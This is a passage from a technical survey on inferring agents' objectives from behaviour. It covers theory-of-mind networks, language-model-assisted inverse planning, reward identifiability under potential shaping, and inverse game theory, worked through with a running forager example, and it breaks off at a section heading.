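The network does not have to output a reward function. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the description of an agent's character to two numbers, the descriptions of agents with the same favourite object still clustered together. With eight numbers and more complicated agents, they found no visible structure until they added a training penalty that forced the network to compress its description. Such a network can therefore contain information about an objective in a form that is hard to read.

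All these agents acted alone. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, using one model to predict several types of teammate from different observers' viewpoints.

### Using one's own policy as the model

Raileanu and colleagues used the agent's own network to infer the other player's goal, instead of building a separate model of that player. The network chooses the agent's actions from the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the other player's goal. To interpret the other player's move, the agent runs the same network from that player's position with the two goals exchanged. It then adjusts its estimate of the other player's goal to make the observed move more likely. The inference produces a single best guess from a fixed list of goals. They trained the network on the agent's own reward from the game.

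This is inverse planning with a trained policy in place of the planner. The agent made ten adjustments after each move. In the coin game, increasing the number of adjustments from one to five improved performance by 6.9%, while increasing it from ten to twenty improved performance by less than 0.45%.

In a competitive recipe game, two players needed overlapping ingredients, and there were only enough for one to finish. The inferring agent won about 75 to 80% of games against three kinds of opponent that did not infer goals, but lost by a wide margin to an opponent that was told the inferring agent's goal. Across the coin, recipe and door games, it settled on the right goal in about 60 to 80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of those correct inferences came within the first five steps. Inference took longer in the door game, which is also harder for this method because an agent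 must learn both roles before it can use its own policy to understand a partner in the other role.

The method assumes that the other player would act as the observer would if they had the same goal. Suppose each step reduces A's reward by 1 but B's by 3, because B tires easily. If B prefers berries, the apples are worth 4 − 3 = 1 to it and the berries 8 − 9 = −1, so it goes to the apples with probability 0.88. A would choose apples with the same probability if it had no preference. A will therefore usually reach the wrong conclusion about B, and watching more trips will make it more confident. One way to reduce this error is to train the observer on agents with different step penalties, as in the ToMnet experiment.

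### Language models that propose hypotheses

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, kept the Bayesian calculation but had a language model generate the hypotheses about the target's preferences. The language model also estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis, which replaces solving the planning problem. A short calculation then applies Bayes' rule to give a probability for each hypothesis. The method needs no training beyond what the language model has already had.

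In the main test, the target moves between rooms looking for lunch. It can see from the start that the Chinese restaurant is open, but it has to walk further to find out about the Mexican and Japanese restaurants. It walks until it can see the Japanese restaurant, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the target probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it is open, no strong preference explains the walk.

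GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, and Gelpí and colleagues ran each method ten times. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, their Bayesian method gave the correct hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step. Two more elaborate prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, gave it 3.7% and 0.3%, and raised the probability that the target preferred Chinese food, which is what it ended up eating. When the Japanese restaurant was open, the Bayesian method gave the same hypothesis 0.3% and put 41.8% on three hypotheses that involved weak preferences or none.

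A second study used ten routes and seven language models, and compared the answers with an exact Bayesian calculation. The full method's answers correlated significantly with the exact ones for all seven models, and the correlation reached 0.94 with GPT-4o. Asking for an answer directly or asking for step-by-step reasoning produced no significant correlation for any model tested. GPT-4o performed equally well whether the final calculation was done by the model or by ordinary arithmetic, but some smaller models performed much better with ordinary arithmetic. Those models apparently produced usable estimates of how likely each action was, but made errors when combining them.

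The method also has to account for uninformative actions. In another test, a character called Carol watches her colleague Alice choose four meals, but three times illness or a lack of options keeps Alice from eating what she likes. The Bayesian method put 37.1% of the probability on two of Alice's true preferences, compared with 4.7% for direct prompting, which mostly produced guesses that she liked plain or comforting food. If the berry bush is bare, B goes to the apples under every hypothesis, so the likelihoods in the formula are equal and A should not change its beliefs.

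The results were less even on MMToM-QA, a benchmark of questions about a person searching for things in an apartment. The method answered 67.5% of the questions about goals correctly, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier text-based method and 74.0% for people. Its whole lead over the earlier method came from questions in which the person's beliefs change along the way, where it scored 80.4% and the earlier method scored 30.7%. When the person acted on a false belief, it scored 46.6% and the earlier method scored 68.0%. This is a serious weakness, because inferring the goal of someone who is mistaken about where things are is a basic task for an observer.

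The method also requires a lot of computation, because the full version calls the language model separately for every hypothesis at every step. The language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores for plain prompting are poor predictors of how current models would score.

### Other minds as programs

Sometimes an observer can predict behaviour without any idea of the objective. A driver who sees someone waiting at a crossing can expect them to walk when the light changes, wherever they are going. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this observation in a method called ROTE. A language model reads a record of what the target saw and did, and writes many short Python programs that could have produced it. The method then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that fit best. Each program predicts one action at each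 step, and the method allows a small, equal chance of every other action. Under Boltzmann choice, by contrast, mistakes that lose more value are less likely.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in Construction, a gridworld with coloured blocks, and in Partnr, a simulated household. The targets in Construction were ten hand-written programs, with behaviour ranging from patrolling the walls to carrying green blocks to a corner, and people acting out the same ten tasks. The targets in Partnr were language-model agents doing chores. One baseline prompts a language model directly for the next action. Another, AutoToM, uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs and then does inverse planning. The table shows each method's best accuracy across three language models.

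| Target | ROTE | Direct prompting | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in Construction, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People in Construction, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Language-model agents in Partnr, next step | 54% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE was also significantly more accurate than a network trained to imitate the targets. The comparison with inverse planning is weaker evidence for ROTE. AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three language models in every test, although random guessing among Construction's six actions would be right about 17% of the time. Its implementation probably failed with those models, and a planner written for the gridworld might have done far better.

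Jha and colleagues also describe ROTE as matching human accuracy at predicting people. When the targets were the hand-written programs, they found no significant difference between ROTE and human predictors, but this doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. The averages also obscure a difference that matters for value learning. ROTE was better than people at predicting repetitive routines, such as walking up and down, but people were much better at predicting targets with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

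ROTE's main advantage is its speed when predicting many steps. Writing the programs takes longer than a single direct prompt, but after that, predicting further steps takes almost no time. The programs can also be reused. After ROTE had watched a target for 20 steps in one layout, the same programs predicted its next ten actions in a different layout more accurately than any baseline, though less accurately than in the original.

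Jha and colleagues state that ROTE predicts only actions. A person could find something like an objective in a program, but only by interpreting it. Two programs that fit the record equally well could also suggest different objectives, such as seeking berries and walking three steps east.

### Separate estimates of preferences and beliefs

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network like ToMnet to output explicitly what ToMnet leaves implicit. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and beliefs about which destinations are open. All the destinations are open, so any belief that one is closed is false.

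The network receives ten of a pedestrian's past walks, five recent ones and the first part of the current one. From these it estimates the pedestrian's preferences, beliefs and current destination. The training data include the true values of all three. To predict the destination, the network must use its estimates of the preferences and beliefs, along with the current path. An experimenter can therefore change one of those estimates and see whether the prediction changes sensibly.

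One of the baselines was a Bayesian inverse planner. Its prior came from the pedestrian's past visits, and its likelihood made a step more probable the closer it brought the pedestrian to a candidate destination. Halfway along the path, the network picked the right destination in 36.3% of walks and the planner in 34.8%. A rule that always chose the pedestrian's most frequent destination was right in 12.3%. By the end of the path, the planner reached 93.1% and the network 55.6%, even though the last point on the path is the destination itself. The network averages over all the points and has no signal for which one is last. The planner also benefited from a likelihood that closely matched how the simulator generated paths. An experimenter who computes the target's policy can supply a similarly well-matched likelihood.

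The structure did help when pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training. With the full path visible, the network reached 51.9% on these combinations, compared with 43.6% for a similar network that had the same labels but did not have to base its predictions on its estimates.

The network estimated preferences reasonably well, but beliefs were much harder to infer. It was right about 76.1% of them, but each pedestrian believed at most five of the 24 destinations were closed, so always answering "open" would have been right at least 79% of the time. On a stricter score that measures only how well it detected the closed destinations, the network got 33.3%, compared with zero for always answering "open". Removing the belief estimate changed the accuracy of its destination predictions by less than one percentage point.

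Changing the estimates gave a similar result. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those typical of another category, the predicted probability of that category rose by an average of 0.14 to 0.34. Marking the pedestrian's destination as closed lowered that destination's predicted probability by only about 0.02. They also gave the simulated pedestrian the same altered preferences or beliefs and let it choose a new destination. The network's top prediction matched the new destination in only 6 to 22% of cases, and its top five predictions included it in 33 to 47%.

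An experimenter who wrote the targets already has the labels, but nobody has them for real pedestrians. Doering and colleagues do not claim that the network could have inferred the preferences and beliefs from behaviour alone.

### Which methods output an objective

The methods differ in what they need and in what they return:

| Method | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse planning | Actions, candidate objectives, rules of the environment | None | Probability of each objective |
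| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded behaviour, features, rules of the environment | Match between predicted and observed features | Reward weights |
| ToMnet | Past episodes and the current one | What the target did next | Actions, objects consumed, squares visited |
| Own policy as model (Raileanu and colleagues) | The other player's moves | The observer's own reward | Best guess at the goal |
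| Language model with Bayes' rule (Gelpí and colleagues) | Description of the scene and actions | None beyond the language model's own | Probability of each hypothesis about preferences |
| Programs (ROTE) | What the target saw and did | None beyond the language model's own | Weighted programs that predict actions |
| Structured network (Doering and colleagues) | Past, recent and current paths | True preferences, beliefs and destinations | Preferences, beliefs and destination |

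ToMnet and ROTE only predict behaviour, so an experimenter cannot directly compare their output with the objective the target was given. The other five methods produce output that can be compared with that objective, though it is not always a full reward function. Raileanu and colleagues' agent picks the target's goal from a fixed list. Doering and colleagues' network estimates how often a pedestrian would choose each destination, which shows how the pedestrian ranks the destinations but not how far they would walk to reach one.

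An output described as an intention may not be an objective either. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained a network to recognise a partner's intentions in Overcooked, such as picking up an onion, from labels supplied by the game. Their agent uses the recognised intentions to decide which group of training partners a new partner most resembles, then switches to a policy trained for that group. It outperformed a single policy trained to work with every partner, and the advantage grew with the number of training partners. But both players in Overcooked earn the same reward, so the agent has recognised how its partner tends to work, not a separate objective.

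## Why the same behaviour fits several objectives

All these methods work from behaviour, and the same behaviour can be consistent with more than one objective. A small sample always leaves some doubt, and some doubts remain however long the observer watches. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine a single objective or only narrow the possibilities to a set. This is difficult even when a single target acts alone, and other players add more ambiguity.

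Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes reward functions that give the same number to every state and action. If food and steps are worth nothing to B, for example, going to the apples is as good as doing anything else, so it is optimal. One of Ng and Russell's remedies was to pick the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which breaks ties but adds no evidence about B.

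Boltzmann choice does rule out the zero reward. If B valued both trips equally, it would split its visits evenly between the bushes, and A can see whether it does. But many other reward functions predict exactly the visits A sees.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a large family of such reward functions in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

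R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. The agent receives a bonus when it enters a state with a high potential and pays it back when it leaves. Over a path of T steps, the potential of every state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

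Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

On an endless path with γ below 1, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If the path ends, the final state has zero potential by convention, so the term is also zero. Either way, the total changes by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every path from the same starting state. In a given state, the value of every action therefore changes by the same amount, Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and the best action stays the same. Boltzmann probabilities also stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between action values.

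For example, suppose B prefers berries and does not discount (γ = 1). Give a potential of 2 to the square one step along the path to the berries, 4 to the next square, and 0 to the start and both bushes:

| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 5 |
| Shaped | −1 + 2 − 0 = 1 | −1 + 4 − 2 = 1 | 7 + 0 − 4 = 3 | 5 |

The last step now earns 3, the same as the single step to the apples. A could therefore conclude that B likes both foods equally and enjoys the walk to the berries. Under both explanations, B goes to the berries with probability 0.88. B would not pace up and down for the bonus either, because a step back from the second square to the first earns −1 + 2 − 4 = −3, so stepping back and forward again earns −2 in total, as it did before.

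The explanations give different predictions in a new layout. With both foods 1 step away, B would take the berries with probability 0.98 if it prefers them, but 0.5 if it only enjoyed the walk. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares two reward functions that differ by a potential in every state. The new layout contains states that A has never observed, so A's data do not limit the rewards there. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

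### What a second environment adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much of the reward a single policy leaves undetermined. Their target makes random errors according to a version of the Boltzmann rule, and the observer knows everything except the reward, including the target's exact policy. They proved that whatever values the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. For example, a grid of 25 squares with four moves has 100 rewards, one for each move in each square. The four move probabilities in each square must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 75 independent numbers and leaves 25 undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions. In a fixed environment,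 the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes to events that never occur under the target's policy.

The same behaviour can fit several objectives because the value of an action combines its immediate reward with the later rewards it leads to. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can separate the two by watching an agent with the same reward function act under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. The observer then knows every reward except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect the agent's choices in the tasks they studied, because those tasks never end.

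The forager example shows why a second discount factor helps. Suppose A also watches an impatient forager that has B's tastes but a discount factor of 0.5. If it prefers berries, the trip to them is worth −1 − 0.5 + 7 × 0.25 = 0.25. If it enjoys the walk instead, the trip is worth 1 + 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 2.25, because more of the reward comes early. The apples are worth 3 in both cases. The impatient forager therefore goes to the berries with probability 0.06 if it prefers berries and 0.32 if it enjoys the walk, so A can find out which explanation is right by counting the forager's trips.

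Observing behaviour in two environments does not always identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it with another potential in the second. That shaped reward then fits all the data, as the true reward does. Cao and colleagues add that when two environments only just meet their condition, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments, and treats separately the case of two experts who differ only in their discount factors. An experimenter can easily program two such experts in a simulation,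 but with real people, someone would first have to establish that both want the same thing, which is the kind of fact value learning is supposed to discover.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared what an observer can learn from different kinds of data. An observer learns less from a target that never makes mistakes than from one that makes Boltzmann errors. If B never made mistakes, it would go to the berries whether they were worth 7 or 70, since either is enough to justify the walk. If B makes Boltzmann errors, it goes to the apples more often when the berries are worth 7 than when they are worth 70, so an observer who knows beta can work out how much B likes the berries.

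Even then, the observer cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping or by how they are spread over chance outcomes. Suppose B slips half the time when it crosses a muddy patch. B may lose 2 each time it slips, or lose 1 on every crossing because it dislikes mud. Its average loss per crossing is 1 either way, so it behaves identically. But if rain makes B slip every time, the two rewards predict different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues proved that this ambiguity alone allows the inferred reward to be almost anything wherever the dynamics of a new environment differ from the old ones. The result no longer holds if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome. The usual definition of a Markov game has this restriction, which is a good reason for experimenters to keep to it.

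This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best policy for the environment where the data came from. But comparisons can reveal more about the objective than watching behaviour can. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited noisy comparisons between pieces of paths, including single steps, determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. If A could ask B to choose between taking one step towards the berries and staying still, A would soon learn whether B enjoys walking. The theorem requires the answers to contain Boltzmann errors, because the error rate shows how strong each preference is.

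### When the target's reasoning is unknown

These results assume that A knows how B turns its objective into behaviour. If A does not know beta, it cannot distinguish a careful B with mild tastes from a careless B with strong ones, because multiplying every value by ten and dividing beta by ten leaves B's choice probabilities unchanged. A low beta also makes each choice less informative. At beta = 0.1, B goes to the apples with probability 0.55 if it has no preference and 0.45 if it prefers berries. One trip to the apples then raises A's probability of "no preference" from 0.50 to only 0.55, compared with 0.88 at beta = 1.

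A mistake in B's planning can be more damaging than random error. Suppose beta is 1 again, but there is an even chance that B looks only 1 step ahead and so always takes the apples. The probability of a trip to the apples is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.94 if B has no preference and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56 if it prefers berries. After one such trip, A's probability of "no preference" is 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.56) = 0.63.

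More trips do not help for long. If B's eyesight stays the same and it keeps going to the apples, A's probability of "no preference" changes as follows:

| Trips to the apples | B known to weigh both trips | B may be short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 10 | Above 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 20 | Above 0.99 | 0.52 |

If B weighed both trips, it would eventually go to the berries by mistake, even if it had no preference. The longer B goes without making that mistake, the more likely it is to be short-sighted, and a short-sighted B takes the apples whatever it prefers. With unlimited data of this kind, A would be sure that B is short-sighted, and A's probability for B's preference would return to 0.50.

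### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

A knew which kind of short-sightedness to consider. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without any such knowledge. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and limits. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward function that together would produce it.

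Every reward function fits, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. If B always goes to the apples, for example, all of these pairs explain it:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the trip with the highest value | Each food is worth 4 and each step costs 1 |
| Picks the trip with the lowest value | Each food is worth −4 and each step is worth 1 |
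| Always goes to the apples | Zero for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever B does, and 0 for anything else |

Watching B in more layouts cannot rule out all the wrong pairs of planner and rewards. In any layout, a planner that seeks the lowest value under the negated rewards chooses exactly as a normal planner would under the original ones. Someone who wants to help B would feed it if one pair were correct, keep it away from food if another were, and have no way to help if a third were.

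Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, would not identify the true planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Running a planner on its reward function gives the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest planner-reward pair that fits it. A program that has the policy needs only a few more instructions to build an absurd pair, such as a planner that always outputs that policy and a reward of zero. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits the policy can be. Negating both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so the true pair always has an opposite of about the same complexity.

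Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the pair of planner and reward most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd pairs, because it must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much those people would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of human planning would have to include such details. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. They offer the claim about complexity as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable pair.

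They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions (assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake), which observation alone cannot supply. They compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they presumably already share such assumptions.

### Replies, and attempts to learn biases

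One reply is that the same argument would also undermine physics. Somebody could divide the history of the universe into laws of nature and starting conditions, using an absurd law that lists every event. This does not trouble physicists, because a few short laws account for an enormous number of events. If human behaviour comes from a planner pursuing a reward, the planner and reward together may be the shortest description of that behaviour, and an absurd pair would have to contain them plus some extra instructions.

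This objection to the conjecture about complexity is reasonable, but it does not make the inference reliable. If it holds, simplicity would favour the true pair over its opposite by only a few instructions, and the size of that advantage would depend on the programming language. The objection also assumes that the shortest program for human behaviour contains a recognisable planner and reward, which nobody has shown.

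A more practical response is to accept that an observer needs assumptions and look for weak ones. In a small environment, the experimenter can tell A which planners are possible. The forager example allowed two, and neither would deliberately choose the worse trip. But this gives A knowledge that nobody has about people.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a target plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows the target's rewards in some of the environments, or that the target is close to optimal. Their observer used a neural network designed to imitate planning. In the version with known rewards, they trained the network to predict behaviour in 7,000 gridworlds, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards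 that best explained behaviour in 1,000 others. In the other version, they trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

The test used 12 kinds of simulated target. One planned optimally, and five had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or a weakness for nearby rewards. The other six were copies of these with Boltzmann errors. Shah and colleagues measured how much true reward an optimal planner would earn by using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

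| How the observer's network modelled the target | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to make Boltzmann errors | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither form of help | 2.6% |

The last result is expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because without help nothing led the network to the true rewards rather than any others that fitted. The two forms of help made a large difference. For the short-sighted target with Boltzmann errors, which most resembles B, learning from known rewards scored 95.6% and assuming Boltzmann errors alone scored 90.8%.

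Shah and colleagues were less optimistic than these averages suggest, because the network was a poor planner. When the target was optimal, an exact planner that assumed optimality scored 98.1%, while the learned versions scored about 87%. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their results are more mixed, because an exact planner can fail badly when its model of the target's mistakes is wrong. The same planner scored only 8.7% when the otherwise optimal target made Boltzmann errors, and it averaged 71.9% across all 12 targets, which is worse than either learned version. The scores are also a weak measure of how closely the inferred rewards matched the true ones, since finding the single best square was often enough to earn nearly the maximum.

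An observer can learn more about the preferences of a person with a known bias than about those of a rational person. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a hole, with a reward in each of two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one they prefer.

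More recent methods get their assumptions about people from language models. When Gelpí and colleagues had GPT-4o propose preferences for someone looking for lunch, it did not propose that the person was trying to eat as badly as possible, presumably because its training on human writing made such hypotheses unlikely. These assumptions make it possible to infer preferences from behaviour, but nobody has written them down.

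### Choosing layouts that separate the hypotheses

An experimenter can also learn more about the target's objective by changing the environment, because optimal behaviour in a new environment can rule out reward functions that fit the behaviour in the old one. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proved that if the experimenter can choose any dynamics, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. Some ambiguity remains, because adding a constant to an optimal agent's rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change its behaviour.

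The number grows so slowly because a well-chosen environment can halve the range of possibilities. Suppose that B never makes mistakes, apples are worth 4 and are 1 step away, and berries are worth somewhere between 4 and 20. If A puts the berries 9 steps away, B will go to them only if they are worth more than 12. If B does, A can move them to 13 steps away to find out whether they are worth more than 16. Four such choices narrow the width of the range from 16 to 1.

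When the observer can only choose from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh recommend picking the most informative one at each stage, which they show is close to the best strategy. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the observer acts for a person in a series of tasks, and the person demonstrates what to do whenever the observer's choice surprises them. The observer tries to infer enough about the person's rewards to make such surprises rare in new tasks.

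These methods rely on the target planning well. A short-sighted B would not see berries 9 steps away, so it would take the apples, and A would wrongly conclude that the berries were worth 12 or less. When A is unsure how far B looks, it should choose a layout where that matters less.

Information theory gives a way to compare layouts. A bit is the amount of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If A gives one hypothesis probability p and the other 1 − p, its uncertainty in bits is

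H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A's uncertainty is 1 when the hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when A is certain. The information in B's choice is how much A can expect its uncertainty to fall.

In the original layout, with an even chance that B is short-sighted, B goes to the apples with probability 0.75 (the average of 0.94 and 0.56). A's probability of "no preference" is then 0.63, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.953 bits. Otherwise B goes to the berries, which only a B that weighs both trips would do. A's probability of "prefers berries" is then 0.88, which leaves 0.527 bits. The expected reduction is

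1 − (0.75 × 0.953 + 0.25 × 0.527) = 0.15 bits

The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Layout | What A knows about B's planning | Information in one choice |
|---|---|---|
| Apples 1 step away, berries 3 | B weighs both trips | 0.47 bits |
| Apples 1 step away, berries 3 | B may be short-sighted | 0.15 bits |
| Both foods 1 step away | B may be short-sighted | 0.26 bits |

If A doesn't know how far B looks, it loses about two thirds of the information in the original layout. Moving the berries closer recovers some of it, because even a short-sighted B can then see both foods. The advantage grows with more trips. In the original layout, A would never learn a short-sighted B's preference, but with both foods one step away, enough trips would reveal it.

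The new layout still provides less than 0.47 bits because B would now take the berries half the time if it had no preference, so a trip to the berries is weaker evidence that B prefers them. The experimenter could fix this by covering the single step to the berries in mud, so that it carries a penalty of 3 instead of 1. Both foods would stay in view, and the trips would have the same values as in the original example. One choice would then provide the full 0.47 bits, even if B is short-sighted, as long as it takes the mud penalty into account.

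## Inferring objectives from agents that respond to one another

So far, B has always found food at the bush it walked to. Suppose a rival, C, now gets to the berries first half the time, so that B finds nothing but still loses 3 for the walk. A trip to the berries is then worth 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 on average if B has no preference, and 0.5 × 8 − 3 = 1 if it prefers berries. The apples are still worth 3, so B usually takes them, with probability 0.98 if it has no preference and 0.88 if it prefers berries. Seeing B choose the apples once raises A's probability of "no preference" from 0.50 to only 0.53. A single choice now gives A about 0.03 bits of information, compared with 0.47 when B was alone.

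B's choice depends on how often it expects C to win, which may differ from how often C actually does:

| How often B expects C to be first | Apples, if no preference | Apples, if B prefers berries | "No preference" after one trip to the apples | Information in one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.47 bits |
| A quarter of the time | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.21 bits |
| Half the time | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.03 bits |
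| Always | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

An observer that overlooks C can badly misjudge B's preference. If B prefers berries but expects to lose half the races, it goes to the apples on about nine trips out of ten, and A would soon be almost certain that B has no preference. If A knows about C but B does not, A gives almost no weight to a choice that carries 0.47 bits of information.

What B expects C to do may depend on what B thinks C expects B to do. Inverse game theory avoids this regress by assuming that the agents' expectations of one another are correct.

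### Payoffs that make the observed play an equilibrium

Game theory usually starts with payoffs and predicts how people will play. Inverse game theory starts with the play and looks for payoffs that could have produced it. The usual assumption is that the players are at a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Every action that a player could have switched to then gives an inequality. If player 1 chooses action i with probability x(i), player 2 chooses action j with probability y(j), and U(i, j) is player 1's payoff, then for every action k:

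Σ x(i) y(j) U(i, j) ≥ Σ y(j) U(k, j)

Many payoff tables satisfy these inequalities, including a table of zeros. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) try to recover the whole set in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*. Researchers can narrow the set later, for example by assuming that the game is symmetric.

The foragers make a simple two-by-two game. B and C each choose a bush at the same time, with the same distances as before. Both prefer berries, which are worth 8 to them, and if they choose the same bush they share the food equally. Each cell gives B's payoff first:

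| | C goes to the apples | C goes to the berries |
|---|---|---|
| B goes to the apples | 1, 1 | 3, 5 |
| B goes to the berries | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A knows everything about this game except w, the value of the berries to B. Every day, A sees B at the apples and C at the berries. B gets 3 at the apples and would get w/2 − 3 by sharing the berries with C. If B is at an equilibrium, w/2 − 3 is at most 3, so w is at most 12. A can't tell whether B has no preference (w = 4) or prefers berries (w = 8), because B would get less by sharing the berries in both cases.

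The game has two other equilibria. In one, B always goes to the berries and C always goes to the apples. In the other, each independently goes to the berries on two thirds of days. B mixes like this only if it is indifferent between the bushes, since otherwise it would always choose the better one. The apples give it 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3 = 7/3 on average, and the berries give it 1/3 × (w − 3) + 2/3 × (w/2 − 3) = 2w/3 − 3. These are equal only when w = 8.

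| What A sees | What A can conclude about w |
|---|---|
| B always at the apples, C always at the berries | At most 12 |
| B always at the berries, C always at the apples | At least 4 |
| Each at the berries on two thirds of days, independently | Exactly 8 |

In the last case, A learns B's payoff from how often C goes to the berries, because C's frequency is what makes B indifferent.

### Play that doesn't match the assumed equilibrium

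These conclusions can be wrong if B and C are not playing an equilibrium. Suppose both go to the berries on the first day because each expected the other to stay away. If A treats this as an equilibrium, it infers that w/2 − 3 is at least 3, and so that the berries are worth at least 12 to B, when their true value is 8.

A can also assume the wrong kind of equilibrium. If B and C take turns at the berries, each is there on half of all days. If A looks only at these frequencies and assumes that B and C choose independently, it will conclude that B is indifferent when C goes to the berries half the time, which gives w = 6.67. A could avoid this error by recording the two choices together, since the record would show that B and C are never at the same bush.

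Even when the players are at an equilibrium, observing only that equilibrium reveals little about the rest of the game. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows this with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can also settle for hunting hares. If both always hunt stag, the inequalities require only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. They don't constrain the payoffs when the other player hunts hare. One payoff table that satisfies them makes stag the better choice whatever the other player does, which removes the hare equilibrium. Another creates new equilibria in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

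The same paper proves that an observer can estimate this set of rewards in a Markov game to any required accuracy if it can sample the outcome of any combination of actions in any state. The bound on the number of samples grows with the number of combinations, which is 25 per state for two agents with five actions each and 3,125 for five such agents. More samples make the estimate of the set more precise, but they don't rule out the strange games in it.

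### What errors reveal

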